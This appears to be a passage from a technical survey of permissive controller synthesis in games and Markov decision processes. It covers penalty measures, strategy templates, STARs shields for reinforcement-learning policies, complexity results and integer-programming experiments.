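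Near-optimal multi-strategies nevertheless have a simple form, which combines two memoryless multi-strategies. The controller follows σ₁ for k steps and then switches permanently to σ₂. The first has the lowest discounted penalty among multi-strategies that merely avoid losing, with no duty to reach the goal. The second wins from wherever the first has left the play. If c is the discounted penalty of σ₁, and the penalties under σ₂ never add up to more than c₂, then the combination has a discounted penalty of at most

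c + λᵏc₂.

For c₂ = 100 and λ = 0.9, following σ₁ for 66 steps brings the combination within 0.1 of c. No winning multi-strategy can have a penalty below c, because winning is stricter than not losing. Requiring the controller to reach the goal therefore does not change the infimum of the penalties, only whether some multi-strategy attains it. The same construction works for mean penalties when the controller can win from every state, because a long first phase outweighs the second.

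For parity objectives, however, where plays go on forever, Bouyer and colleagues proved in 2011 that a multi-strategy with the lowest mean penalty always exists.

For both discounted and mean penalties, deciding whether the controller can bring the penalty down to a given threshold, or arbitrarily close to it, is in NP and in coNP. Every correct answer, yes or no, therefore has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A certificate for "yes" lists the allowed edges in each controller state. A certificate for "no" has to describe how the environment responds to each of the exponentially many sets the controller could allow. It can still be short because one ranking of the states determines all of these responses. The environment always moves to the highest-ranked state that the controller allows.

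### Timing as a source of freedom

Timed systems were the original motivation for the 2009 paper. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks, whose transitions can depend on the clock readings and reset them. An ordinary strategy chooses an action and an exact delay, such as 0.5 seconds, which no physical device can reproduce precisely. In *Permissive strategies in timed automata and games*, Bouyer, Fang and Markey (2015) instead let the controller propose an action and an interval of delays, from which an opponent picks the actual delay. An interval of length ℓ has penalty 1/ℓ, so a single point has an infinite penalty. Penalties add up until the play reaches its target.

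Their main example has one clock, which starts at 0. From the first location, the controller can move to the second at any time before the clock reads 2. Acting in the second location leads to the target if the clock reads at most 1, and to a third location if it reads between 1 and 2. From the third location, the controller can reset the clock and return to the second.

A cautious controller allows a delay of up to 0.5 in the first location and then any delay until the clock reads 1. In the worst case, the opponent uses the full 0.5 in the first location, so both intervals have length 0.5 and the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. A better controller risks missing the deadline by allowing a delay of up to 1 in the first location. If the opponent uses all of it, the controller allows almost one more unit in the second location, which may send the play to the third. There the controller can wait for any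 length of time without penalty, and after the reset it again has a full unit to reach the target. The penalty is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the longer route requires less precision at each step.

With one clock, the lowest penalty can be computed in polynomial time, both for timed automata and for games in which the environment also has actions. The corresponding strategy may be only almost optimal. In the example, the second interval's length can be arbitrarily close to one unit but must be less, because the clock's value must stay below 2.

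Adding up the penalties can still favour short routes that require high precision. One step with an interval of 0.2 has penalty 5, and ten steps with intervals of 1 have a total penalty of 10, although a device with an error of half a second could follow only the longer route. Clement, Jéron and colleagues (2020), in *Computing maximally-permissive strategies in acyclic timed automata*, therefore score a strategy by the shortest interval it proposes. Their algorithm handles any number of clocks, but only in automata and games without cycles. A designer who knows the precision of the hardware can compare it directly with the shortest interval. There is still a case for adding up penalties where errors accumulate, which was one reason Bouyer and colleagues preferred shorter runs in 2015.

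### Weighing penalties against costs

A multi-strategy with a low penalty may allow high-cost routes to the goal. In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, Brihaye and Goeminne give each edge a cost for crossing it and a penalty for blocking it. The paper extends *Multi-Weighted Reachability Games* (2023), which did not deal with permissiveness. In their example, a multi-strategy that guarantees a cost of at most 6, the lowest possible, has a penalty of at least 12. Most of that penalty comes from blocking one edge that leads to a detour. Leaving the edge open reduces the penalty to 2 but raises the worst-case cost to 16.

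The problem is harder with bounds on both cost and penalty. Deciding whether some multi-strategy meets both bounds is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm would exist only if every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory had one. One difficulty is that the controller may need to remember how much cost and penalty the play has already accumulated. A play close to its cost bound needs a direct route, while another play in the same state may still have room for a detour. Sorting successors also no longer works, since one successor can be better on cost and another on penalty.

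If the designer decides in advance whether cost or penalty matters more and uses the other only to break ties, the threshold problem is in NP. Otherwise, Brihaye and Goeminne's algorithm takes exponential time to compute the whole Pareto frontier, the list of cost and penalty pairs in which neither number can improve without worsening the other. For a shield, the designer would be able to see from the frontier how much worst-case performance is lost with each reduction in penalty.

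### Several players with their own goals

The games so far treat everything outside the controller as an opponent. Goeminne and Monmege consider several players, each of whom wants to reach their own target set. A profile gives every player a multi-strategy. The profile is a permissive Nash equilibrium if, whichever allowed strategies the players pick, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a permissive subgame perfect equilibrium, this also holds after every possible history, including those in which someone has already deviated.

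These requirements limit freedom in a way that has no counterpart in two-player games. Suppose a player has two allowed moves, one that can lead to a win for that player and one that can lead to a loss. Then, under some choice of allowed strategies, the player takes the losing move when the other move would have won, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Therefore, wherever a profile gives a player a choice during play, every allowed continuation must have the same outcome for that player. A player who could force a win by leaving the profile must also win in every continuation the profile allows.

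Goeminne and Monmege give each player a main penalty for edges blocked along the plays that the profile allows, and a retaliation penalty for edges blocked after someone has left the profile. In one of their two-player examples, a permissive Nash equilibrium has main penalties of 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Allowing one more edge lowers player 1's main penalty to 1, and the profile is still a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because there is a state off the allowed plays where player 2 could win by switching to another move. In the subgame perfect equilibrium they construct, player 2 blocks two edges in that state, with weights 10 and 1, and has a main penalty of 11.

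Deciding whether a permissive equilibrium of either kind exists within given penalty bounds takes polynomial space if the bounds are written in unary, where a bound of 100 has length 100. The same holds if the designer also requires certain players to reach their targets in at least one allowed play, or in all of them.

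## Permissiveness when the objective requires repeated progress

A drone that must keep returning to its charger never completes its task, so its controller has to keep blocking moves for as long as the drone flies. Suppose the drone can stay on patrol or fly to the charger, and from the charger it can only return to patrol. The Büchi objective requires it to visit the charger infinitely often. The controller can allow any finite number of patrol steps before each visit, but it must not let the drone patrol forever, so staying on patrol does not become a mistake at any particular step.

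The drone's freedom depends on when the controller blocks a move, as well as on which move it blocks. One controller may block "stay" at every step, and another only after a thousand steps of patrol. Both block the same edge and have an infinite total penalty, but the second leaves the drone far more freedom. Inclusion ranks the second controller higher, but by the theorem of Bernet and colleagues, there is no largest winning multi-strategy.

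### Average penalties

For objectives that require repeated progress, Bouyer and colleagues proposed in 2011 to use the mean penalty, with an infinite penalty for any play that violates the objective.

Suppose "stay" has weight 2 in the drone game, and a multi-strategy allows both moves for n steps after each return to patrol, then blocks "stay". In the worst play, the drone never leaves early, so each round takes n + 2 steps and adds a penalty of 2. The mean penalty is therefore 2/(n + 2), which is 1 for n = 0, where the controller always blocks "stay", 0.2 for n = 8 and 0.02 for n = 98.

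The mean penalty also ranks multi-strategies that inclusion cannot compare, such as the two memoryless ones in the L, M, R game. If every edge has weight 1, forbidding the edge from L to M has a mean penalty of 1/2, because a play can visit L at most every second step. Forbidding the edge from R to L has a mean penalty of 1, because a play can stay in R forever, where the controller blocks an edge at every step.

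Events that happen only finitely often do not affect a long-run average. In the same game, a multi-strategy that allows five passes through M before it forbids the move from L to M has the same mean penalty, 1/2, as one that never allows a pass. A controller could also dictate every move for the first million steps without changing its mean penalty. The mean penalty is therefore a poor measure for a learner with discounted rewards, whose return comes mostly from the early steps.

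### Translation into a mean-payoff parity game

To compute the lowest mean penalty, Bouyer and colleagues turn the problem into a mean-payoff parity game. Every edge in such a game carries a payoff, and the controller tries to maximise the long-run average payoff while meeting a parity objective. A play that violates the parity objective has a payoff of −∞. The translation builds on their earlier one for reachability games, in which the controller picks a set of edges to allow and the environment then follows one of them. It makes three changes:

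- Instead of a cost, the controller's choice has a payoff of −2 times the total weight of the blocked edges. All other moves have payoff 0.
- A move from an original environment state passes through one extra state, so that every original step takes two steps.
- Every new state gets the largest priority in the original game, so the new states do not affect who wins.

The factor of 2 in the payoffs compensates for the doubled number of steps. In the drone game, allowing both moves on patrol has payoff 0, and allowing only the flight to the charger has payoff −4. The best achievable payoff is the negative of the lowest achievable mean penalty.

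The controller always has an optimal strategy in a mean-payoff parity game. If the environment has no choices, the controller can play in rounds. In round i, it first visits a state with the required even priority and then follows the cycle with the highest average payoff for i steps. Each visit takes a bounded number of steps while the rest of the round grows, so the visits' effect on the average shrinks to zero. Bouyer and colleagues extend this to games with an environment by induction on the number of states where the environment has a choice. A multi-strategy with the lowest mean penalty therefore exists for every parity objective.

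In the drone game, this multi-strategy increases n after every visit to the charger and has a mean penalty of exactly 0.

As in the reachability case, the new game can be exponentially larger than the original. Bouyer and colleagues avoid this with a second translation that goes through the outgoing edges one at a time. The controller blocks or allows each edge, and whenever it allows one, the environment decides whether to make that edge its current choice. After the last edge, the play follows the environment's latest choice. The environment can still play optimally this way, because here too it only needs to rank the successors in advance. The second game has polynomial size, so deciding whether the controller can achieve a given mean penalty is in both NP and coNP.

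They compute the actual values with an algorithm that works on the original graph. With n states, e edges, d priorities and largest weight W, it takes O(n^(d+3) · e · W) time, which is exponential only in the number of priorities. For a Büchi objective with 100 states, an edge between every pair of states and weights of 1, the bound is about 10¹⁴ steps, ignoring constants, compared with 10³² for solving the second translation directly. Because the bound grows in proportion to W, counting blocked edges is easier than giving them finely graded weights, which requires a larger W.

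### Waiting times and memory

The optimal multi-strategy for the drone needs unlimited memory because it has to count ever longer waits. Bouyer and colleagues use a two-state mean-payoff parity game, in which the controller makes all the moves, to show that this is unavoidable. Staying in the first state gives a payoff of 1 per step, but the controller must visit the second state infinitely often, and each visit takes at least one step with payoff 0. By waiting longer before each successive visit, the controller can bring its average payoff up to 1. A controller with finite memory never waits more than some fixed number of steps m, because if it waited longer than it can count, it would repeat itself and wait forever. Its average is therefore at most m/(m + 1), which is 0.9 for m = 9 and 0.99 for m = 99.

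A real shield has finite memory, so it can only approximate the optimum in games like this one. The approximation needs little memory, since a counter up to 1,000 takes only ten bits. A designer may not want the exact optimum anyway, because the optimal multi-strategy lets the time between charges grow without limit, and any real battery would eventually run out.

If the battery lasts for a known number of steps, the requirement to recharge in time is a safety property, so a largest multi-strategy exists. In the drone game, it allows both moves until the drone must leave to meet the deadline. The mean penalty is more useful for deciding where to block. For co-Büchi objectives, such as the one in the L, M, R game, a memoryless multi-strategy achieves the lowest mean penalty.

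### Strategy templates

Another way to avoid choosing a limit is to describe the winning strategies by conditions on infinite plays. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* does this with three kinds of condition on the controller's edges:

- The controller must never take an unsafe edge.
- It may take a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live-group is a set of edges. If a play visits the starting state of any of these edges infinitely often, it must also take edges from the group infinitely often.

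The paper's main example has six states, a to f. From a, the controller can stay or go to b, c or d, and from d it can go to a, b or e. Three different objectives lead to the following templates:

| Objective | Condition |
|---|---|
| Never visit f | d to e is unsafe |
| Visit c or d infinitely often | a to c and a to d form a live-group |
| Visit b only finitely often | a to b, d to b and d to e are co-live |

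A memoryless multi-strategy for the second objective must forbid staying in a, because the play could otherwise stay there forever. The template lets the controller stay in a for any finite time before each visit to c or d. No multi-strategy can represent this set of strategies, even with unlimited memory, because one that allows every finite delay also allows an infinite delay.

For a Büchi objective, the algorithm works backwards from the states that the play must revisit. It first adds all states from which every path leads there. It then finds the controller states with an edge into this set and makes those edges a live-group. It adds those controller states to the set and repeats, so each live-group brings the play one layer closer to its target. This takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges. For general parity objectives, the worst-case time is the same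 as for Zielonka's algorithm, a standard method that computes a single winning strategy.

Extracting an ordinary strategy from a template takes linear time. The controller discards the unsafe and co-live edges and then rotates through the remaining edges of each state. If an edge fails during operation, the controller can often find an alternative in the template immediately. For the second objective in the table, a controller that always goes from a to d can switch to c if the edge to d becomes unavailable.

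### What templates miss

A template captures every winning strategy for safety objectives, but not for Büchi objectives. In a smaller game with only the states a, b and d, the controller must visit d infinitely often, and the template requires it to keep taking the edge from a to d. But the controller can also win by going from a to b first. The environment then moves either to d or back to a, and if it moves back to a, the controller goes directly to d. If the environment moves to d every time, the controller never takes the edge that the template requires, so the template excludes this winning strategy. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) gives examples of the same kind of loss in games where both players move simultaneously.

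These omissions matter most when an engineer combines objectives. In the six-state game, suppose one objective requires the controller to visit b only finitely often, and a second, parity objective allows it either to visit b infinitely often or to stay in a forever. Staying in a satisfies both. The template for the parity objective leaves out that solution and puts the edges towards b in a live-group, while the template for the first objective makes the same edges co-live. The algorithm tries to resolve the conflict by avoiding a and d in the long run, and it wrongly reports that the controller, which can win from every state, cannot win from any.

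Such failures seem to be rare in practice. On more than 1,400 benchmark games with several objectives, the paper's tool never returned a winning region that was too small. When objectives arrived one at a time, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a solver that started again each time. In a separate test on more than 200 games, most templates still had no conflict after 30% of the edges had failed at random.

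According to the same paper, an earlier construction by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz captures all winning strategies, but it takes more computation and discards many joint solutions when objectives are combined. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends templates to games with numerical objectives, in which the controller must keep an energy level or a long-run average high enough.

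A template gives no score, so two templates can only be compared by the strategies they contain. A template also cannot serve as a shield by itself. The drone could still go to the charger after any finite delay, so a live-group never rules out a particular action.

### Shields with adjustable interference

Anand and colleagues' shields, called STARs, turn a template into a rule for each step that shifts the action probabilities of a finished randomized policy according to the history. The template comes from the MDP's transition graph, without its probabilities or rewards. If the objective must hold on every run, the construction treats random transitions as an opponent's moves. If it only has to hold with probability 1, the construction keeps those transitions random and uses the algorithm from *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024).

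Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield changes it as follows:

- If a is unsafe, its new value is 0.
- If a is co-live, its new value is μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has already taken a in this state).
- If a belongs to a live-group, its new value is μ(a) + γ · (number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group).

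Other actions keep their values. The shield sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the shield's enforcement gets stronger, and an operator can change it while the system runs, for example when the battery is low.

Suppose the drone's policy stays on patrol with probability 0.99 and flies to the charger with probability 0.01. Without a shield, the drone stays for 99 steps on average before leaving. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.005, the probability of leaving rises to 0.1 after one step on patrol and to about 0.5 after ten. The average stay falls to about four steps. With γ = 0.001, it is about 31 steps.

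The threshold θ makes the objective certain rather than very likely. With γ = 0.1, the probability of staying falls to 0.005 after 1,970 consecutive stays, and the shield then removes the option to stay. Every STARs shield with fixed parameters therefore has a longest possible wait, like the finite-memory controllers in the two-state game. Such a shield also removes a co-live action after at most about 1/γ uses, or ten for γ = 0.1.

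Counting allowed actions would barely distinguish these two settings, because both leave the drone a choice at nearly every step it is likely to reach. They differ in how strongly they change the probabilities.

### How close the shielded policy stays to the original

Anand and colleagues prove that a STARs shield can leave short histories almost unchanged. For any length l and any margin ε > 0, there are values of γ and θ such that every history κ of length l that could still be extended to a successful run satisfies

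Pr(κ under the shielded policy) > Pr(κ under the original policy) − ε.

The proof relies on the counters not growing far in l steps, so a small enough γ hardly changes the probabilities in that time. Because the parameters depend on l, a shield with fixed parameters may eventually change the agent's behaviour a great deal. The margin also has to be small compared with the probabilities. After 20 choices between two equally likely actions, each history has a probability of about one in a million, so a margin of 0.001 would guarantee nothing. The proof does allow much smaller margins, because it bounds the change in proportion to the original probability.

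When rewards are discounted, those after some number of steps contribute almost nothing to the return, so preserving the early histories preserves nearly all of the return. For any ε > 0, γ and θ can be chosen so that the shielded policy's return is within ε of the original policy's. The theorem assumes that the controller can achieve the objective from every state. If it cannot, Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy behind a safety shield that keeps it inside the winning region.

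Average rewards require stronger assumptions, because the agent has to alternate forever between collecting rewards and making the required visits. Suppose the drone collects its rewards in one valley, and the charger is in another valley that the drone cannot leave. The first visit to the charger then ends its rewards permanently, however small γ is. For Büchi objectives, the theorem therefore also requires that every state can be reached from every other. For general parity objectives, it further requires that the controller can get from every state with an odd priority to one with a higher even priority (here the largest recurring priority decides the winner). Without such conditions, the shield might lead the agent into a region with poor rewards, since it has no information about where the rewards are.

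Under these assumptions, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already satisfies the objective with probability 1, even without a shield. In practice, the shield makes the required visits more frequent. When the objective must hold on every run, Anand and colleagues show that suitable parameters can guarantee any visit frequency up to one divided by the number of states. In a model with 100 states, that limit is one visit per 100 steps. More frequent visits usually require a larger γ, but the reward guarantee relies on a small one, so a designer cannot expect the full benefit of both theorems at once.

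The theorems also assume that the objective stays achievable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for cases where it may not. The shield revises its specification during operation and weakens the goals only when necessary. In a mine-pump model and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with this shield kept near-optimal rewards and fully complied with the specification, while fixed controllers often earned far less.

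### Experiments with STARs

Anand and colleagues measured the trade-off between visits and rewards in 383 randomly generated grid worlds, with sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward, then used a shield to make it visit a separate target region, and recorded its visits and rewards over 100,000 steps. As γ increased, the robot visited the target more often and earned less reward. The effect was stronger when the target was far from the rewards, because each visit took longer. Simply making the policy more random produced far fewer visits at similar rewards, and no amount of added randomness raised the visit frequency beyond a low level. They could not compare STARs with the closest existing shield for such objectives because its software was not publicly available.

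Shields were computed for models of a two-agent cooking game with 68,000 to 2.2 million states. The largest model took about an hour, but the designer has to do this computation only once, before deployment.

The most striking result comes from a simulated lunar lander, where the theorems do not apply. The lander's true state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield used only a 60-by-60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. The policy had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to bring it down on a randomly placed pad. Over 200 random starts, the results were:

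| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield stopped the lander from leaving the area or touching down beside the pad, but it did not steer the lander towards the pad. This may explain why its successful landings took the longest. The 87% success rate depends on a well-chosen γ. On the grid, the shield would have guaranteed that every run reached the pad, so the 13% of runs that failed show the limits of such a crude model.

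## Permissive controller synthesis for Markov decision processes and stochastic games

Bouyer and colleagues defined their penalties for games without chance, where each play either meets the objective or fails. But no single run can violate a requirement such as "crash with probability at most 0.01" or "arrive within five moves on average". Whether a controller can allow a risky action in one state then depends on how much risk it allows in all the others. Dräger and colleagues developed a framework for making these decisions together in stochastic games, and therefore also in MDPs. A lot of later work builds on it.

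The framework covers bounds on the probability of reaching a set of target states and on the expected total reward. Rewards are non-negative numbers attached to actions, and they can also represent the time or energy an action uses. A probability bound is a special case of a reward bound, because if a run earns a reward of 1 on reaching the target and then ends, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the target.

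All multi-strategies in the framework are memoryless. A deterministic one allows a fixed set of actions in each controller state, while a randomised one draws the set at random on every visit. The allowed set therefore cannot depend on the history, although the agent may use the history to choose from it. Removing the actions that a deterministic multi-strategy blocks leaves a smaller model in which some memoryless strategy always produces the worst expected reward, so the guarantee of a sound deterministic multi-strategy also holds for a learner that changes its behaviour during a run.

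### Static and dynamic penalties

The designer sets a penalty ψ(s, a) ≥ 0 for blocking action a in controller state s. Let θ(s)(B) be the probability that the multi-strategy θ allows exactly the set B in s. The local penalty in s is the expected weight of the blocked actions:

pen_loc(θ, s) = Σ_B θ(s)(B) · Σ ψ(s, a) for a outside B.

For a deterministic multi-strategy, this is just the total weight of the actions it blocks in s. The static penalty adds up the local penalties over all controller states:

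pen_sta(θ) = Σ_s pen_loc(θ, s).

The dynamic penalty adds them up along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and takes the worst expected total:

pen_dyn(θ) = sup E[pen_loc(θ, s₀) + pen_loc(θ, s₁) + …],

where the supremum ranges over all compliant strategies and all environment strategies, and environment states have a local penalty of 0. Without chance or randomisation, this is the total penalty that Bouyer and colleagues used for reachability games.

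The static and dynamic penalties can rank the same two multi-strategies in opposite orders. Suppose every action has weight 1 and a robot passes through a doorway 50 times in each run. One multi-strategy blocks a single action at the doorway. Another blocks one action in each of 20 states along a side corridor, which the robot enters at most once per run and with probability at most 0.1. The static penalties are 1 and 20, but the dynamic penalties are 50 and at most 2.

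The static penalty doesn't depend on how often runs visit a state, or whether any do. A multi-strategy can safely allow every action in a region that no run can enter. If keeping a region open would require blocking one action in each of its 100 states, blocking the one action that leads into it instead lowers the static penalty from 100 to 1. The dynamic penalty does count visits, but only those of the compliant agent that meets the most restrictions, so it can be high even when other compliant agents meet hardly any.

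Dräger and colleagues caution that penalties are for comparing multi-strategies and may mean nothing on their own. Under the same weights, a multi-strategy with a penalty of 2 is more permissive than one with a penalty of 4, but not necessarily twice as permissive.

### The robot example

In the robot example from the first section, the robot must reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Suppose every action has weight 1 and the designer uses static penalties. The best deterministic multi-strategy allows both south and east at the start. It blocks only going north from the location the robot reaches by going south, so its penalty is 1. If the designer relaxes the limit to 16 moves, the multi-strategy can allow that action too, and the penalty falls to 0.

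With the limit of 5 moves, a randomised multi-strategy achieves a penalty of 0.7. In the location where north was blocked, it allows only east with probability 0.7 and both north and east with probability 0.3, so the robot can now go north on up to 30% of its decisions there. (The paper prints "north" instead of "east" for the set with probability 0.7. This must be a slip, because the multi-strategy would then allow the robot to always go north, which breaks the limit.)

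### What randomisation changes

Dräger and colleagues use an MDP with a single decision to prove that randomised multi-strategies can beat deterministic ones. Action a₁ earns a reward of 1, action a₂ earns nothing, and both end the run. The expected reward must be at least 0.5. Blocking a₂ has a penalty of 1, and blocking a₁ has none.

A deterministic multi-strategy that allows a₂ is unsound, because a compliant agent could always choose a₂. The only sound deterministic multi-strategy allows just a₁ and has a penalty of 1. A randomised multi-strategy can allow only a₁ half the time and only a₂ the other half, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 with a penalty of 0.5. With a single decision, the static and dynamic penalties are equal, so the proof applies to both.

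This randomised multi-strategy never gives the agent a choice, even though its penalty is half that of the deterministic one. Exactly one strategy complies with each of the two multi-strategies. A multi-strategy that allows only a₁ half the time and both actions the other half would have the same penalty of 0.5, but it would give the agent a choice.

For static penalties, there is always an equally good multi-strategy in which each state has at most two possible sets of allowed actions, one inside the other. For dynamic penalties, requiring this form can raise the penalty. In the paper's counterexample, the controller must reach a goal with probability at least 0.5 by taking b instead of c, and then d instead of e. Blocking c or e has a penalty of 1, and blocking b has none.

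If one set of allowed actions must lie inside the other, the best multi-strategy blocks c and e with probability 0.71 each, for a dynamic penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. A multi-strategy without this restriction can allow only b half the time and only c the other half, and then always block e. Half of its runs never reach the second decision, so its dynamic penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This second multi-strategy has the lower penalty but always allows just one action, while the first allows more than one on about 29% of visits to each state.

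Under static penalties, an optimal randomised multi-strategy may not exist. The proof uses two states, s and t. In s, the agent can stay or move to t, and it earns a reward of 1 for moving. The expected reward must be at least 1, so the agent must eventually move. Blocking "stay" has a penalty of 1.

A multi-strategy that blocks "stay" with probability ε on each visit is sound for every ε > 0, because the agent eventually has to move. Its static penalty is ε, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 but, like the discounted penalty in the two-state reachability game, cannot be 0.

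The dynamic penalty in this example is 1 for every ε, because an agent that stays whenever it can makes 1/ε decisions in s on average, each with a local penalty of ε. The penalty is therefore the same for ε = 0.01, where the agent makes 100 decisions on average, as for ε = 1, where it makes only one. The total penalty had the same weakness in the reachability version of this game.

Dräger and colleagues left open whether an optimal randomised multi-strategy always exists under dynamic penalties. An optimal deterministic one always exists for both penalty types, because a finite model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless multi-strategies.

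### Computational complexity

The permissive controller synthesis problem asks whether some sound multi-strategy has a penalty of at most a given threshold. It is NP-hard for both penalty types, with or without randomisation. The proof reduces the Knapsack problem to this one. The Knapsack problem asks whether some selection of items has total value at least V and total weight at most W.

In the version for deterministic multi-strategies and static penalties, the run starts by moving to one of n states with equal probability. Each state represents an item. The agent has two actions there:

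- "Try" leads to the goal with a probability equal to the item's value, scaled to be at most 1, and otherwise to a dead end.
- "Wait" leaves the agent where it is. Blocking it has a penalty equal to the item's weight.

If the multi-strategy allows "wait", the agent may never reach the goal from that state, so blocking "wait" corresponds to packing the item. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is the total value of the packed items divided by n, and the static penalty is their total weight.

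Suppose three items have values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and weights 5, 4 and 3, and the agent must reach the goal with probability at least 0.3. The values of the packed items must then total at least 0.9. Packing the last two items achieves this with a penalty of 7, while the other two pairs have penalties of 8 and 9. Unlike in reachability games without chance, the controller cannot choose which actions to allow in each state separately, because a restriction in one state can make up for a permission in another.

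With randomisation and static penalties, the multi-strategy could block "wait" with a tiny probability and incur almost no penalty. The proof for that case adds states and penalties to remove this advantage.

The problem is in NP for deterministic multi-strategies, since a computer can check a proposed multi-strategy in polynomial time. Dräger and colleagues show only that it is in PSPACE for randomised ones.

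The best probabilities can be irrational, which is one obstacle to a better bound. In another of their games, the multi-strategy blocks one action with probability z and another with probability z′. The reward requirement is z · z′ ≥ x, and the static penalty is z + z′. The penalty is lowest when both probabilities equal √x, so with n such pairs the lowest total is 2(√x₁ + … + √xₙ).

Deciding whether this total is below a threshold would solve the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. This is hard because the sum may be so close to that number that a computer needs a great many digits to tell which is larger. When the paper appeared, nobody had shown that the problem is in NP, and an NP algorithm for randomised permissive synthesis would have proved that it is.

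### The integer program

Dräger and colleagues find deterministic multi-strategies by mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Efficient general-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

For static penalties, the variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s) is the expected reward guaranteed from s. The rewards are first scaled so that no expected total exceeds 1. For a requirement that the expected reward from the initial state s₀ be at least b, the program is

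minimise Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)) − x(s₀)

subject to these constraints:

- x(s₀) ≥ b.
- Σ_a y(s, a) ≥ 1 in every controller state s, so at least one action remains.
- x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ_t P(s, a)(t) · x(t) + (1 − y(s, a)) for every action a in every controller state s.
- The same inequality without the last term for every action in every environment state.

The first part of the objective is the static penalty. The second part breaks ties between multi-strategies with equal penalties in favour of the one with the higher guaranteed reward. If all penalties are whole numbers, the second part cannot outweigh a difference in penalty.

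The third constraint ensures that x(s) is no higher than the reward under the worst allowed action. If the multi-strategy blocks action a, the last term adds 1 to the right-hand side, and the constraint has no effect because x(s) is at most 1. Every environment action counts as allowed, since the controller cannot block any.

These constraints are not enough when an agent can loop without earning reward. In the example with states s and t, allowing "stay" adds only the constraint x(s) ≤ x(s), which is always true. The solver could then set x(s) to 1 even though an agent that stays forever earns nothing.

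To prevent this, the program gives every state a rank. Whenever x(s) is positive, each allowed action in s must either earn a reward or have at least one possible next state with a lower rank. An agent therefore always has some chance of moving down the ranks, and it cannot do so forever without earning a reward. In the example, "stay" leads only back to s, so it never reaches a lower rank. The solver must block "stay", because setting x(s) to 0 would violate the requirement.

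For dynamic penalties, the program has additional variables for the expected future penalty in each state, and it minimises this penalty in the initial state. It also needs a constant large enough to switch off the constraints for blocked actions. The paper's safe value for this constant grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and local penalties of at most 1, it is about 10¹¹. A smaller constant still gives a sound multi-strategy, though possibly not an optimal one.

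Solvers produce a series of improving solutions, each a sound multi-strategy. An engineer can therefore stop the computation early and lose only some permissiveness. This is useful when a system has to compute a new multi-strategy while it is running.

One of the paper's optimisations makes the search faster but may remove harmless actions that a learner could use. If several actions in a state have a penalty of 0, the program allows at most one of them, because allowing more would not improve the score. A designer who wants a learner to keep those actions has to give them a positive penalty.

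### Approximating randomised multi-strategies

The same program cannot handle randomised multi-strategies, because multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown rewards would make the constraints nonlinear. Dräger and colleagues instead restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/M for some whole number M. They prove that, for both penalty types, each state needs at most two possible sets of allowed actions.

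They then build a larger game in which a deterministic multi-strategy can represent the random choice. Each controller state first leads to one of several new states with fixed probabilities, which are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for M = 10. The multi-strategy assigns each new state to one of the two sets. In the robot example, it could assign the states with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 to "east only" and the state with probability 0.3 to "north or east", which gives the required 0.7 and 0.3.

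The number of new states grows only with the logarithm of M. For static penalties, the result is within ε of the optimum if M is at least the sum of all penalties in the model divided by ε. With 1,000 actions of weight 1 and ε = 0.1, M = 10,000 is enough, which requires 14 new states for each original controller state.

### Experiments

Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of models. For the largest model of each kind, the table compares the time for finding a single strategy with the time for finding an optimal deterministic multi-strategy, using the Gurobi solver and all optimisations.

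| Model | States | Single strategy | Multi-strategy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s | 0.01 (dynamic) |
| Android stock monitor | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s | 0.0013 (static) |
| Energy sharing | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s | 52 (static) |
| Investor | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s | 1 (static) |
| Team formation | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s | 0.890 (dynamic) |
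| Sensor network | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.65 s | 2 (static) |

The penalties are not comparable between models because each model has its own weights. Within a model, they can show how much a stricter requirement raises the penalty. In the energy-sharing model, the controller had to limit the probability that a selfish user deviates from a protocol. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

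A multi-strategy can sometimes meet its guarantee by blocking very few actions, as in the investor model. The investor decides when to reserve shares in a market that can periodically ban investments. The multi-strategy had to guarantee 90% of the highest expected profit, with a penalty of 1 for each blocked action. The optimal penalty was 1, so the multi-strategy blocked only one action in the whole model. After buying shares immediately, the investor could act freely and still expect at least 90% of the maximum profit.

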